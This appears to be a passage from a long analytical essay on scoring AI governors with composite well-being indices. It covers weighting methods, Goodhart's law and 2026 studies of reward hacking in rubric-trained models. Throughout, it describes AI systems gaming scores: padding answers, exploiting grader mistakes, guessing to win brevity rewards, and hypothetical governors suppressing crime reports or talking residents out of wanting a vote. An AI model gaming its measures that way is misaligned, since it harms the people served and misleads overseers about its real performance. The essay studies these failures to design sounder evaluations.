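Another statistical method gives a deprivation more weight when fewer people suffer it, on the reasoning that going without hurts more when everyone else has enough. In one version, the weight is the share of people who are not deprived. If 10 per cent of a town is hungry, hunger adds 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to the town's poverty score before any rescaling. If hunger spreads to 90 per cent, it adds the same amount, 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A governor scored this way could lower the hunger component by letting a famine spread from half the town to nearly all of it.

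A more lenient method scores each place using the weights that favor it most, so that nobody can complain of being judged by outside standards. This would put all the weight on order for the GPT-5-mini town and give it a score of 0.997 out of 1, even though all its residents died. Designers usually prevent this by setting a minimum weight for each indicator, which means they are choosing weights again.

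### Asking the people who live with the result

Several methods take the weights from the population itself. One infers them from life satisfaction. The analyst collects people's satisfaction scores along with facts about their health, income and so on, and finds the numbers $\beta$ that best fit

$$\text{satisfaction} = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots + \varepsilon$$

The $\beta$s become the weights. The analyst drops $\varepsilon$, which covers temperament and anything else specific to the person. The economist Erik Schokkaert defends this by arguing that a cheerful disposition shouldn't cancel out the effect of being unemployed.

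This method can detect trade-offs that people would struggle to put into words. But if residents who have never had a say in decisions have stopped minding, satisfaction will hardly vary with how much say people have, and voice will get a weight near zero. A governor that talked people out of wanting a vote would then benefit both from their higher satisfaction and from a score that barely counted their lack of a vote. The data also can't separate the effects of hunger and illness if the same people are hungry and ill.

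The alternative is to ask people what they would trade. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) gave 4,608 American adults hypothetical choices between two options that differed only in a few aspects of life, drawn at random from a long list. One option might rate somewhat higher on freedom of choice and the other much higher on quality of sleep. Respondents said which they preferred and how strongly. With enough answers, a regression shows how much each aspect affects people's choices, and those effects serve as weights.

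The largest weight, 0.46, went to the overall well-being of the respondent and their family, so switching this one aspect from "much higher" under the first option to "much higher" under the second moved the average answer by 46 per cent of the scale. Health, financial security and living by one's own values also ranked near the top. Among the 108 main personal aspects, three subjects from Britain's four official well-being questions ranked 11th (life satisfaction), 20th (doing worthwhile things) and 92nd (anxiety). When respondents voted on policies for the whole country instead, freedom of choice rose from ninth place to first, and political rights also got a large weight. A score built on these answers would give substantial weight to things that satisfaction surveys mostly leave out.

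Benjamin and colleagues assume that stated preferences are an unbiased guide to true ones, which they call "surely wrong". Their respondents put social status, high relative income and power over others at the very bottom, although plenty of evidence suggests that people care about status. They may have been describing the preferences they would like to have. That could be an advantage for scoring a governor, since few people would want it to promote snobbery.

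A more serious limit is that the weights hold only for small changes. After a large one, such as a famine, the index can rank some situations but not others. *Composite indices and preference-based measures of wellbeing*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, also warns that preference-based measures need a lot of data. An ordinary composite index needs much less, but its trade-offs are harder to see.

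Since 2011 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has let visitors to its Better Life Index website use sliders to weight 11 topics, including housing, health and civic engagement. The site then re-ranks the countries. Nobody has to accept anyone else's priorities, and visitors can see how much the ranking depends on the weights. But a ministry can't use this method to decide which of two AI governors to keep, because each visitor can get a different ranking.

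Merging everyone's weights into one set brings back the problem of whose judgement counts. Suppose 100 residents each divide 100 points among several services. Ten of them use wheelchairs and each give 50 points to accessible transport, and the other 90 give it none. The median weight is 0 and the mean is 5. Either way, the people who know most about the service have almost no influence over how much it counts.

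### Letting people vote on the outcome

People can also skip the weights and vote on results. Researchers at the AI company DeepMind tried this in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022). Groups of four people played an investment game for real money. In each of ten rounds, one player received ten coins and the other three each received the same amount, between two and ten. Each player chose how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent. A rule then divided the fund among the players. The researchers wanted an AI system to find the rule that people liked best.

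They trained neural networks to imitate about 4,000 people who had played pilot versions of the game. A second AI system then tried out rules on these simulated players and learned by reinforcement which rules won their votes. Finally, new groups of people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted for the one they wanted to play under again. A rule's chance of being used in the last game equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting insincerely.

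| Rival | How it divides the fund | Vote for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 66.2% of 776 |
| Trained human referees | As they see fit, paid £2 per vote won | 62.4% of 244 |
| Libertarian | Each player gets back 1.6 times what they put in | 60.8% of 740 |
| AI trained on purely self-interested players | Mostly to the three poorer players | 57.2% of 736 |
| Liberal egalitarian | By the fraction of their own coins each player put in | 54.5% of 1,744 |

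The winning rule also paid people according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, which favoured those who started with little. But it gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their coins. Its narrowest win was over the liberal egalitarian rule, and the two did not reliably differ in the most unequal games.

The AI Economist's designers fixed the trade-off between equality and productivity by multiplying the two. Koster and colleagues left that trade-off to voters, and the AI's rule achieved a good balance of both. But the AI was trained with simulated players, who voted according to how much each rule paid them relative to their starting coins, because that had best predicted votes in the pilots. A governor trained this way is democratic only to the extent that the predictions are accurate, because any reasons for voting that the model leaves out will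 also be missing from the governor's goals.

Koster and colleagues acknowledge that majority voting can sacrifice a minority. In the unequal games, the minority was the one rich player. The AI trained on self-interested players largely neglected that player and paid the other three, who held three of the four votes. This failed because the rich player stopped contributing and everyone ended up with less. The rich player was protected because the others needed the money. A bedridden resident has nothing comparable to withhold, so the same procedure might give her very little.

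The researchers suggest building protections for minorities into the AI's objective, much as constitutions do, and they reject the idea that their results support "AI government". In a later review, *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), several of them add that votes capture only a limited part of democracy, which also needs deliberation, institutions and representatives. They also warn that people who know their choices will train a system may try to steer it.

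Unlike the residents of a real town, every player in the game had lived under both rules and was still there to vote. If a governor lets some residents die, only the survivors choose whether to keep it.

### How much turns on the weights

Among the five towns, the choice of weights decides whether a town where everyone died outranks one where everyone survived. Suppose order gets a share $w$ of the weight, survival and voice split the rest equally, and the evaluator takes a weighted arithmetic mean of the scaled scores from the earlier comparison. The Gemini town, where everyone survived amid 683 crimes, scores $0.890(1-w)$. The GPT-5-mini town, where everyone died after two crimes, scores $0.997w + 0.017(1-w)$, which is higher than the Gemini town's score when $w$ is above about 0.47.

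| Town | Survivors | Order at 33% | Order at 50% | Order at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Mixed | 3 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Gemini | 10 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Grok | 0 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

An evaluator could give order more than 47 per cent of the weight without particularly favouring it. For example, replacing the crime score with separate scores for theft and violence, and weighting all four indicators equally, would give order 50 per cent. The threshold also depends on the crime count that scores zero, and would rise to 56 per cent if that count were 1,000 instead of 683.

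No method yields weights that everyone must accept, so it is sensible to try many sets of weights and report which rankings stay the same. The evaluators first agree on the lowest weight each indicator could reasonably have, then calculate the scores at the most extreme mixes this allows. With three indicators and a minimum of 20 per cent each, every extreme mix gives one indicator 60 per cent and the other two 20 per cent each. A weighted arithmetic mean changes linearly with the weights, so a town that scores higher than another at all the extremes also scores higher at every mix in between.

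Five towns make ten pairs. If any weights are allowed, only two pairs keep the same order whatever the weights, with the Claude town above the GPT-5-mini and Grok towns because it does at least as well as both on every indicator. If each indicator must have at least 20 per cent of the weight, six pairs keep the same order, and the Claude town is always first. At a minimum of 25 per cent, eight do, and only Gemini against Mixed and Gemini against GPT-5-mini still depend on the weights.

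An evaluator can also draw weights at random and count how often each town scores higher. If every possible mix of weights is equally likely, the GPT-5-mini town beats the Gemini town in about 29 per cent of draws.

Rankings based on real data can be just as sensitive to the weights. Decancq and Lugo cite a 1987 study that ranked 329 American metropolitan areas on indicators such as climate, health, security and the economy. Depending on the weights, 134 of them could come first, 150 could come last, and 59 could come either first or last. Weights matter less when places that do well on one indicator also do well on the others. Among the five towns, those that score well on order tend to score worse on survival and voice, so the weights matter a lot.

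If reasonable weights can't guarantee that a living town outscores a dead one, survival should be a requirement rather than a weighted part of the score. The evaluator could disqualify any town that lost residents to hunger. Only the Claude and Gemini towns would remain, and the Claude town would lead as long as order had more than about 8 per cent of the weight divided between order and voice. People who disagree strongly about the value of order could accept that result.

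### One number or many

Some economists would rather not combine the indicators. In 2009 a commission led by Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi reported to the French government on how to measure progress. When discussing whether today's well-being can last, it compared a single index to a car dial that adds the speed to the fuel left in the tank. The sum is useless to a driver, who needs both numbers. The commission was less hostile to indices of present quality of life, and asked statistical offices to publish the data needed to build different ones.

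Martin Ravallion, who criticized the price the Human Development Index puts on a year of life, went further and argued that a poverty index should not add up deprivations when there is no good basis for the weights. He thought policymakers are better served by the best available measure of each deprivation. A health ministry, for example, can do more with a figure for child deaths than with a 0.02 fall in a composite index.

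One argument for a single number is that it attracts more public attention. Sen had doubts about the Human Development Index when its creator, the Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq, asked for his help. Haq replied that only a single number, as crude as national income but reflecting more of people's lives, could compete with national income in public debate. Haq persuaded him, and the index has since received far more publicity than the tables behind it.

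A single number also makes its trade-offs public. Because the United Nations had published the formula for the Human Development Index, Ravallion could show that the index's weights implied a value of 51 cents for a year of Zimbabwean life. Nobody can do the same calculation when a minister picks a policy by looking at a page of separate indicators.

Governments are still arguing about this. *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators, close to half of them from the Sustainable Development Goals that countries already report on. The group, which includes Stiglitz, also recommends developing a few headline indicators, because a detailed dashboard isn't always the best tool for public communication or high-level decisions. Member states began informal consultations on the proposal in May, and these are meant to lead to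 negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. A September paper summarizing more than 160 submissions found opinion divided between having no headline numbers, a few, or one composite index (United Nations, 2026).

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) favors a dashboard over a score for AI systems. It proposes a Flourishing Value Profile as the default basis for governance and public reporting. For each affected person, group, institution and ecosystem, the profile shows how an AI system has changed six areas of well-being: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. It also covers people's control over their own lives, the uncertainty in the evidence, and whether anyone has fallen below a minimum level. All of this is measured against what would have happened without the system.

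Ruan allows a single score for a specific decision if whoever calculates it discloses the weights and no floor is breached. But Ruan calls the score "an auditable decision aid, not a universal reward function", and says developers shouldn't train a model directly on it. If the evidence or people's values don't settle which of two options is better, Ruan accepts leaving the options unranked.

Ruan's main example compares two firms that use identical AI to halve the labour needed for each unit of output. One lays people off quickly and monitors the rest. The other phases in the change, shares the profits and shortens the working week. The profile has the advantage of showing a difference that a productivity figure would not show. However, the second firm does better in all seven rows, so nobody needs weights to prefer it. A harder case would be a firm that shortened the week but increased the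 monitoring.

A dashboard needs no weights when one option is at least as good on every indicator, or when nobody has to choose. A researcher who only wants to describe the five towns can publish three columns without weighting them. But suppose a ministry has to adopt the institutions of either the Gemini town or the Mixed town, and it sees only the separate figures. The Mixed town had 331 fewer crimes and 79 more posts, but seven more of its residents died. If the ministry picks the Mixed town on these figures, it has decided that fewer crimes and more posts outweigh seven lives. It has weighted the indicators, but it doesn't have to disclose the weights and can use different ones next month.

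The design of the dashboard influences that decision too. An indicator the designers leave out gets no weight unless somebody remembers it, and one in large type at the top probably gets more weight than one on page four. Ruan recognizes that states, firms, experts or majorities could capture the choice of indicators and weights, and recommends independent measurement bodies, rights of appeal and rules that expire unless renewed. Those safeguards are just as necessary when an official weighs the indicators without writing the weights down.

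Publishing the profile is therefore the better choice for an AI governor, but it isn't enough. Anyone who uses the profile to choose between governors should have to state the trade-off in natural units, such as seven lives against 331 crimes and 79 posts, and say whether the choice would survive a reasonable change in the weights. Residents, including those a majority vote would have ignored, can then object to the trade-off itself.

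## Whether a score with many parts is harder to game

An AI governor trained on a crime count can improve its figures by scaring victims out of reporting crimes. Experiments from 2026 suggest that adding indicators does less to prevent such cheating than one might expect, though a common argument for training on a broad score is that cheating on 30 indicators at once is much harder. How much the extra indicators help depends on whether they cover everything essential, whether their errors are independent, and how strongly training optimizes the score.

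Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for control purposes. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which a proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in for a goal, can fail. The basketball example in the table comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019).

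| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the highest score also picks the luckiest errors | A coach who chooses basketball players by height alone ends up with some tall, poor players |
| Extremal | The score leaves the range in which it tracked the goal | More food improves health in a hungry town but not in an overfed one |
| Causal | Somebody changes the measure without changing the goal | A teacher raises pupils' grades without teaching them anything |
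| Adversarial | People with other aims exploit the measure | In an old story about colonial India, people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

A governor in training could run into all four. Manheim and Garrabrant analyse a single measure but note in a footnote that several measures follow similar dynamics.

### Models trained against long checklists

The closest evidence comes from chatbots trained with rubrics, which are checklists that a second model uses to grade each answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own checklist of about 26 criteria on average, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the grader thought an answer met. Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked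 the results but took no part in the training.

With a cheap grader, GPT-4o-mini, the model increasingly learned to exploit the grader's mistakes. Early in training on medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39 per cent of the credit the grader newly gave. By the end, it rejected 65 per cent. The grader's most common mistake was to give credit when an answer met only one of a criterion's two requirements. With a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the rejection rate stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

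Better grading didn't solve the whole problem. The panel preferred the medical model trained with better grading to the untrained one on 85.8 per cent of questions when it used the checklists, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

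Criteria that rewarded answers for containing things carried 90.2 per cent of the checklists' weight, while criteria about being correct or leaving things out carried 8.6 per cent. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this imbalance encouraged the model to pad its answers, though their evidence is correlational and they trained each configuration only once. A flourishing score could easily have the same imbalance, because it is simpler to list what a town should have, such as clinics, schools and public meetings, than to list every way a government can hurt people.

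*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) puts more of the blame on adding the parts together. Under a weighted sum, an answer that misses the most important criterion can make up the points on easier ones. The researchers trained another small model, Qwen3-4B, to give medical advice. The model's score on the usual kind of checklist rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, but its score on criteria written by doctors and kept out of the training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral in text.

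The researchers then kept the wording of every criterion but changed the scoring so that a group of criteria earned credit only if an answer met all of them. This raised the score on the doctors' criteria to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Training the model to give much shorter answers hardly helped (27.1). Rewriting each group as a single standard, with a clause that voided it for failures such as delaying urgent care, raised the score to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's score.

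Both explanations are probably right. Changing how the criteria were combined restored a third of the loss, so adding the scores together must account for a good part of it, and gaps in the checklists could account for the rest. The effect also varied by subject. On criteria kept out of the training, additive scoring lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but the score in writing rose by 16 points. The researchers don't know why writing improved.

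### What extra indicators achieve

Several indicators are still worth using because they cover more of what matters, so a governor can't get full marks for a quiet town where everyone is starving. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), an image-generation model rewarded only for passing GenEval, an automatic check on whether a picture matches its description, often produced simplified pictures with no background. Training on several rewards made such shortcuts milder and delayed them, but they could still take over with long enough training.

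A second argument is that errors may cancel. Suppose each indicator equals a town's true level of flourishing plus an error, and that true levels and errors follow bell curves with the same spread. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two indicators, then averaging $k$ of them leaves an error variance, relative to the variance of the true levels, of

$$v = \rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}$$

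An evaluator who picks a high-scoring town should then expect a share $1/(1+v)$ of its lead over the average town to be real.

| Number of indicators | Real share of the lead, independent errors | Real share of the lead, errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 62% |
| 30 | 97% | 66% |

Thirty indicators remove nearly all of the exaggeration if their errors are independent, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, a third of the lead would still be illusory even with a thousand indicators.

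An AI governor could easily produce errors that affect several parts of the score at once. If it persuades residents to expect less, all their self-reported ratings may rise, and if a resident who lacks everything disappears from the data, every average improves.

Reward models learn from human preferences to grade a chatbot's answers. In "Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" (2023), Thomas Coste and colleagues tested the value of independent errors by training several reward models that differed only in their random starting points. They scored each answer by the average grade, the lowest grade, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models, and they used a larger model in place of human judgement. When the system only picked the best of many answers, the last two rules almost eliminated over-optimization, in which scores rise while the answers get worse.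 With reinforcement learning, those rules reduced over-optimization, but preventing it also required a small penalty for drifting away from the original model.

Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found limits to this approach in "Helping or Herding?", posted later that year. Their ensembles also did better than single reward models, especially when the members' training had differed from the first stage. But all the members shared some faults, such as overrating answers written as lists, and the chatbots learned to exploit them. Taking the lowest of five grades doesn't prevent this, because all five can be too high for the same reason.

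People also argue that faking many figures takes more work than faking one. This is true if different bodies collect the figures and the score depends on all of them. In New York, the police could alter crime reports but not insurers' records of stolen cars. But if the score is a total, somebody can raise it by faking only the parts that are easiest to fake.

The World Bank's Doing Business index combined ten topics, from registering a company to enforcing contracts, and ranked 190 economies. China should have ranked 85th in the 2018 edition, but staff changed its data on three of the ten topics and it ranked 78th, the same as the year before. WilmerHale, a law firm the bank had hired, reported in 2021 that senior officials had pressed for changes while the bank was negotiating with its member countries for more capital. Kristalina Georgieva, the bank's chief executive at the time of the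 changes, disputed the findings. The bank ended the index that September.

The other seven topics gave no protection, because nobody had to alter them to change the score. The people who altered the figures worked for the organisation that published the index, so an evaluator that depends on a governor's goodwill may be as tempted to cheat as the governor is.

### Goods that no indicator covers

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained how rewarding measured work can draw effort away from work that nobody measures. Suppose a teacher can spend an hour drilling pupils for an exam or encouraging their curiosity, and both take the same effort. On a flat salary, she has no financial reason to prefer either and can divide her time as the school asks. If the school pays even a tiny bonus for exam results, an hour of drilling always earns her more, so under these assumptions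 she spends no time on curiosity. A school that wants both may do better to pay no bonus.

An AI model that hasn't yet been rewarded for meeting particular criteria is a little like the teacher on a flat salary. The medical model met more of the doctors' criteria before it was rewarded for meeting different criteria.

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes a many-part score that put people under heavy pressure. From 2001, England's health department rated every public healthcare organization from zero to three stars. The rating summarized about 50 kinds of targets, and a few key targets mattered most. Managers of badly rated organizations risked losing their jobs. One national target was for family doctors to see patients within 48 hours. As a result, patients in many places couldn't book an appointment more than 48 hours ahead.

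Other distortions did much more harm. A House of Commons committee heard in 2003 that an eye hospital in Bristol had met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. Staff had counted 25 patients who lost some of their sight over two years as a result. Holmström and Milgrom's argument predicts this kind of distortion, and it happened under a system with about 50 kinds of targets.

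The English targets also did a lot of good. The National Audit Office found that the share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to about 5 per cent by the spring of 2004. In a 2010 article in the *Journal of Public Economics*, Carol Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland, which had no star ratings, and found that the targets had cut waiting times without apparent damage to other aspects of care. So the harm in Bristol doesn't seem to have been typical.

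Bevan and Hood point out that when an organization reports meeting its targets, outsiders can't tell whether all is well, whether it has neglected something unmeasured, whether it has met the letter of a target but missed its purpose, or whether it has altered the data. They also warn against basing next year's target on this year's result, because managers then hold back. According to a saying about Soviet factories, a wise director exceeds the plan by 5 per cent but never by 25. An evaluator who raises the target whenever a governor does well would create the same incentive.

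A small example shows how much value can be lost when a score leaves out a good. A governor has 10 units of resources to divide among four goods, such as food, health, safety and a voice in decisions. The true value of a division is the sum of the square roots of the four amounts, so each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. The best division gives each good 2.5 units. If the score covers only some of the goods, a governor that maximizes it divides everything among those and gives the rest nothing.

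| Goods in the score | Units for each scored good | True value | Share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.16 | 50% |
| 2 | 5 | 4.47 | 71% |
| 3 | 3.33 | 5.48 | 87% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 6.32 | 100% |

In general, a score that covers $k$ of $n$ goods achieves a share $\sqrt{k/n}$ of the best value. On these assumptions, adding indicators always helps, and a score that covers nine goods in ten loses only about 5 per cent of that value.

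The result depends heavily on the square roots, which imply that a town can have no voice, or no food, and still do fairly well overall. A logarithm describes an essential good better, because it falls without limit as the amount of the good approaches zero. With logarithms, the even division is worth 3.67. A governor scored on three goods still pushes the fourth towards zero, but now the total can fall without limit. When the fourth good is down to a hundredth of a unit, the total is already about −1. If all four goods are essential, a score that covers three of them is therefore no safer, in the end, than a score that covers one.

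Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. They assume that:

- people care about several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better
- the attributes compete for limited resources
- pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than any level of value one might name
- the score leaves out at least one attribute, and that attribute can fall very low.

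Under these conditions, a system that keeps raising the score eventually drives the true value below any given level, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds whichever attributes the designer leaves out and whatever method the system uses. The example with logarithms meets these conditions, but the one with square roots doesn't, because even the worst case for the omitted good does only limited harm.

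Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a website that recommends content. Its owners care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they score the system on only the first two. The true value rises for a while and then falls below where it began. The same happens when the system is scored on any other pair of attributes.

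The second assumption is open to objection, because the attributes of a real town don't always compete. Healthy people also learn more and earn more, for example. Where goods support one another, a governor that raises the measured ones may raise the unmeasured ones too. But this effect tends to end once the easy improvements have been made, and a system under strong pressure to raise its score keeps optimizing after that.

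In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if no change that raises it can lower the true value. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If it gets credit only for the attic, it will prefer cleaning the attic alone to cleaning the other two rooms, even though those two are worth more together. Adding the bedroom as a second indicator makes the proxy unhackable, because no set of rooms that earns more credit is then worth less.

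This works only while the robot's choices are all or nothing. Suppose it can also clean a room on some days and not others. Cleaning the attic every day earns 1 a day and is worth 1. Cleaning the attic nine days in ten and the kitchen every day earns 0.9 and is worth 1.9, so the proxy again favours the worse choice. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a system can vary its behaviour by small degrees like this, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every option exactly as the true value does, or if one of the two treats all options as equal. With a fixed, finite list of options, there is nearly always some useful unhackable proxy. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in that second proof.)

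A governor that sets tax rates and budgets can vary its behaviour by very small amounts, so the strict result applies to it. But Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking. Ranking a single pair of options wrongly makes a proxy hackable, even if no training process would ever reach those options.

### How the formula directs the gaming

The formula that combines the indicators determines which of them is most worth faking. Suppose a town scores 0.2 for food, 0.6 for safety and 0.8 for voice, and the governor can inflate any one of these by 0.1 without improving anyone's life.

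| Indicator inflated | Rise in the average | Rise in the product | Rise in the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, from 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.033 | 50% | 0.1 |
| Safety, from 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.033 | 17% | 0 |
| Voice, from 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.033 | 12.5% | 0 |

With an average, faking any of the three indicators raises the score by the same amount, so the governor will fake whichever is easiest. With a product, it gains most from faking the lowest indicator, and with a minimum, it gains only from faking that one. The advantage of a product or a minimum is that auditors know to check the lowest indicator first. With an average, they have to work out which indicator is easiest to fake, and the governor may know that better than they do.

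The same incentives also shape honest effort. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained small models to solve mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for something easier. In one test, the easier reward was for keeping the answer under 200 tokens (words or parts of words). In the other, it was for giving any negative number, to imitate a faulty grader. The table gives the share of problems that Qwen3-4B solved in at least one of four attempts.

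| How the rewards combined | Solved, with a reward for brevity | Average length (tokens) | Solved, with a reward for negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 63.4% |
| Simple average | 22.0% | 9 | 4.1% |
| 90% correctness, 10% other | 21.3% | 9 | 61.6% |
| Minimum | 21.9% | 9 | 5.1% |
| Gate | 58.1% | 175 | 63.2% |

Under the simple average, the model either stopped reasoning and guessed, or made nearly all its answers negative. Li and colleagues prove for a simplified case that when a formula treats two rewards alike and gives credit for earning either, training ends with the model pursuing whichever it earns more reliably, even if it started out favouring the other. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds that fixed sums can steer training towards easier rewards when every reward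 is meaningful. For a governor, holding another public meeting is likely to be easier than reducing malnutrition.

Giving correctness 90 per cent of the weight worked in one of the two tests, but on a smaller model it failed in both. This is partly because the training method compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question and divides the differences by their spread. If none of the answers is correct, only the easier reward separates them, and the division gives it full effect however small its weight. This step could therefore override weights that a developer has carefully negotiated with residents.

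*MO-GRPO* (2025) addresses the related problem that rewards which vary little between answers tend to have little effect on training. It adjusts each reward for its spread before adding them up. In Li and colleagues' brevity test, this method solved 21.7 per cent of the problems, no better than the simple average.

The failure of the minimum is more surprising, since it gives no reward for a short wrong answer. But it also gives no reward for a long correct answer, however careful, and full reward for a quick guess that happens to be right. This probably explains why the model stopped solving problems. When every reward is either 0 or 1, the product equals the minimum, so this result counts against multiplying as well.

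The gate gives credit for the easier reward only when the answer is correct. If $C$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $B$ is 1 for a brief one and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$C \times \frac{1+B}{2}$$

A wrong answer earns 0, a long correct answer earns ½, and a short correct answer earns 1. The model kept most of its accuracy, and its answers were 44 per cent shorter than under a score that rewarded only correctness.

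We applied the same formula to the five Emergence World towns, with the share of survivors as $C$ and the average of the order and voice scores as $B$. The Claude town gets 0.92, Gemini 0.70, Mixed 0.26, and the two towns with no survivors get 0. This ranking makes more sense than those from the earlier averages, because the Gemini town, where everyone survived, scores well above the Mixed town, where seven residents died.

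In the Claude town, no improvement in order or voice could make up for a first death, because a town with nine survivors can score at most 0.9. In the Gemini town, though, 211 fewer crimes would make up for a death, so a gated score still needs an absolute floor. Li and colleagues also designed the gate for a single main goal. A society has several, and gating the score on all of them means multiplying them together again.

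### How hard the training pushes

Nearly all of these failures get worse with more training, and a score with many parts can work well before they set in. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B against medical checklists in *Rubric Dropout* and had a stronger judge grade its answers to a separate set of questions every 20 steps. The score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the training grader kept rising to 72 per cent. On scientific questions, the score from the stronger judge fell by 21.5 points between its peak and step 600.

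Yang and colleagues also tried leaving out a random half of the criteria at each step, so that the model couldn't count on any one of them. On the scientific questions, the fall shrank to 16.4 points. The peak was about as high as before, so the change mainly slowed the decline.

The example with four goods shows why early training can be harmless. Suppose the score covers three of them, and the governor starts by dividing resources evenly among all four, then gradually moves them away from the fourth.

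| Units left for the fourth good | True value (square roots) | True value (logarithms) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 6.32 | 3.67 |
| 1.5 | 6.27 | 3.53 |
| 0.5 | 6.05 | 2.76 |
| 0.01 | 5.57 | −1.00 |

Taking the first unit away lowers the value by less than 1 per cent with square roots and by about 4 per cent with logarithms. An evaluator watching only the early results could easily conclude that the missing indicator doesn't matter.

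How a score behaves under extreme pressure depends on how large its errors can get. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the gap between the measure and the goal. The strong form becomes more likely if very large gaps are unusually common. A food survey that is always off by a few per cent is therefore less dangerous than one that is usually exact but that a governor can occasionally make completely wrong.

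*Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a system as hacking its reward if training on a reasonable proxy leaves it doing worse, by the true standard, than it did before. If we take the doctors' criteria as the true standard, the medical model that fell from 54.1 to 26.0 counts as reward hacking. An evaluator could test a governor the same way, by comparing its performance before and after training.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that updating the score at regular intervals can also help. At each update, the designer works out which attributes matter most at that moment, relative to the resources they require, and scores the system on those. In the example, the designer would add voice to the score once it had become scarce. They prove that each round improves the true value, provided the system wastes nothing and doesn't change the world faster than people can respond. The second condition could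 be hard to meet with an AI governor that makes thousands of decisions a day, and a designer can't add voice to the score if nobody has noticed that it is falling.

A ministry that uses 30 indicators to choose between three finished governors is optimizing only lightly, and the extra indicators probably improve its choice. A developer who trains a governor for thousands of steps against the same indicators runs a much greater risk that it will game them. The developer needs at least one good measure that is not used in training, and should stop training when that measure starts to fall, as the stronger judge's score did after step 240.

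## Running the evaluation and deciding what the score is for

Holding a measure back from training helps only if evaluators then use it in a sound evaluation. In a hypothetical city, an AI governor decides who gets public housing. After a year, complaints have halved and the waiting list is much shorter, so the mayor wants to extend the scheme. Evaluators can advise her properly only if they made certain decisions before the AI allocated its first home. The table lists those decisions in order. Every number about this city is invented.

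| Step | In the housing scheme | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the mandate and who counts | Allocate 600 homes by need; count all 3,000 households on the list on 1 January | The results cover fewer people than the list |
| 2. Set floors | No household with children sleeps outdoors | Evaluators explain a breach away afterwards |
| 3. Choose indicators from people's reports and outside records | Applicants' own accounts; shelter and hospital records | Reports and records move in opposite directions |
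| 4. Fix goalposts and weights | Lodge a dated copy with the city auditor | A small change in either reverses the result |
| 5. Choose baselines | The existing housing office; a rule that goes by date of application | A one-line rule does as well as the AI |
| 6. Repeat the run and give the uncertainty | A new group of applicants each year, with margins of error | The ranking changes from run to run |
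| 7. Run long enough | One year, with a follow-up after three | Some indicators are still getting worse at the end |
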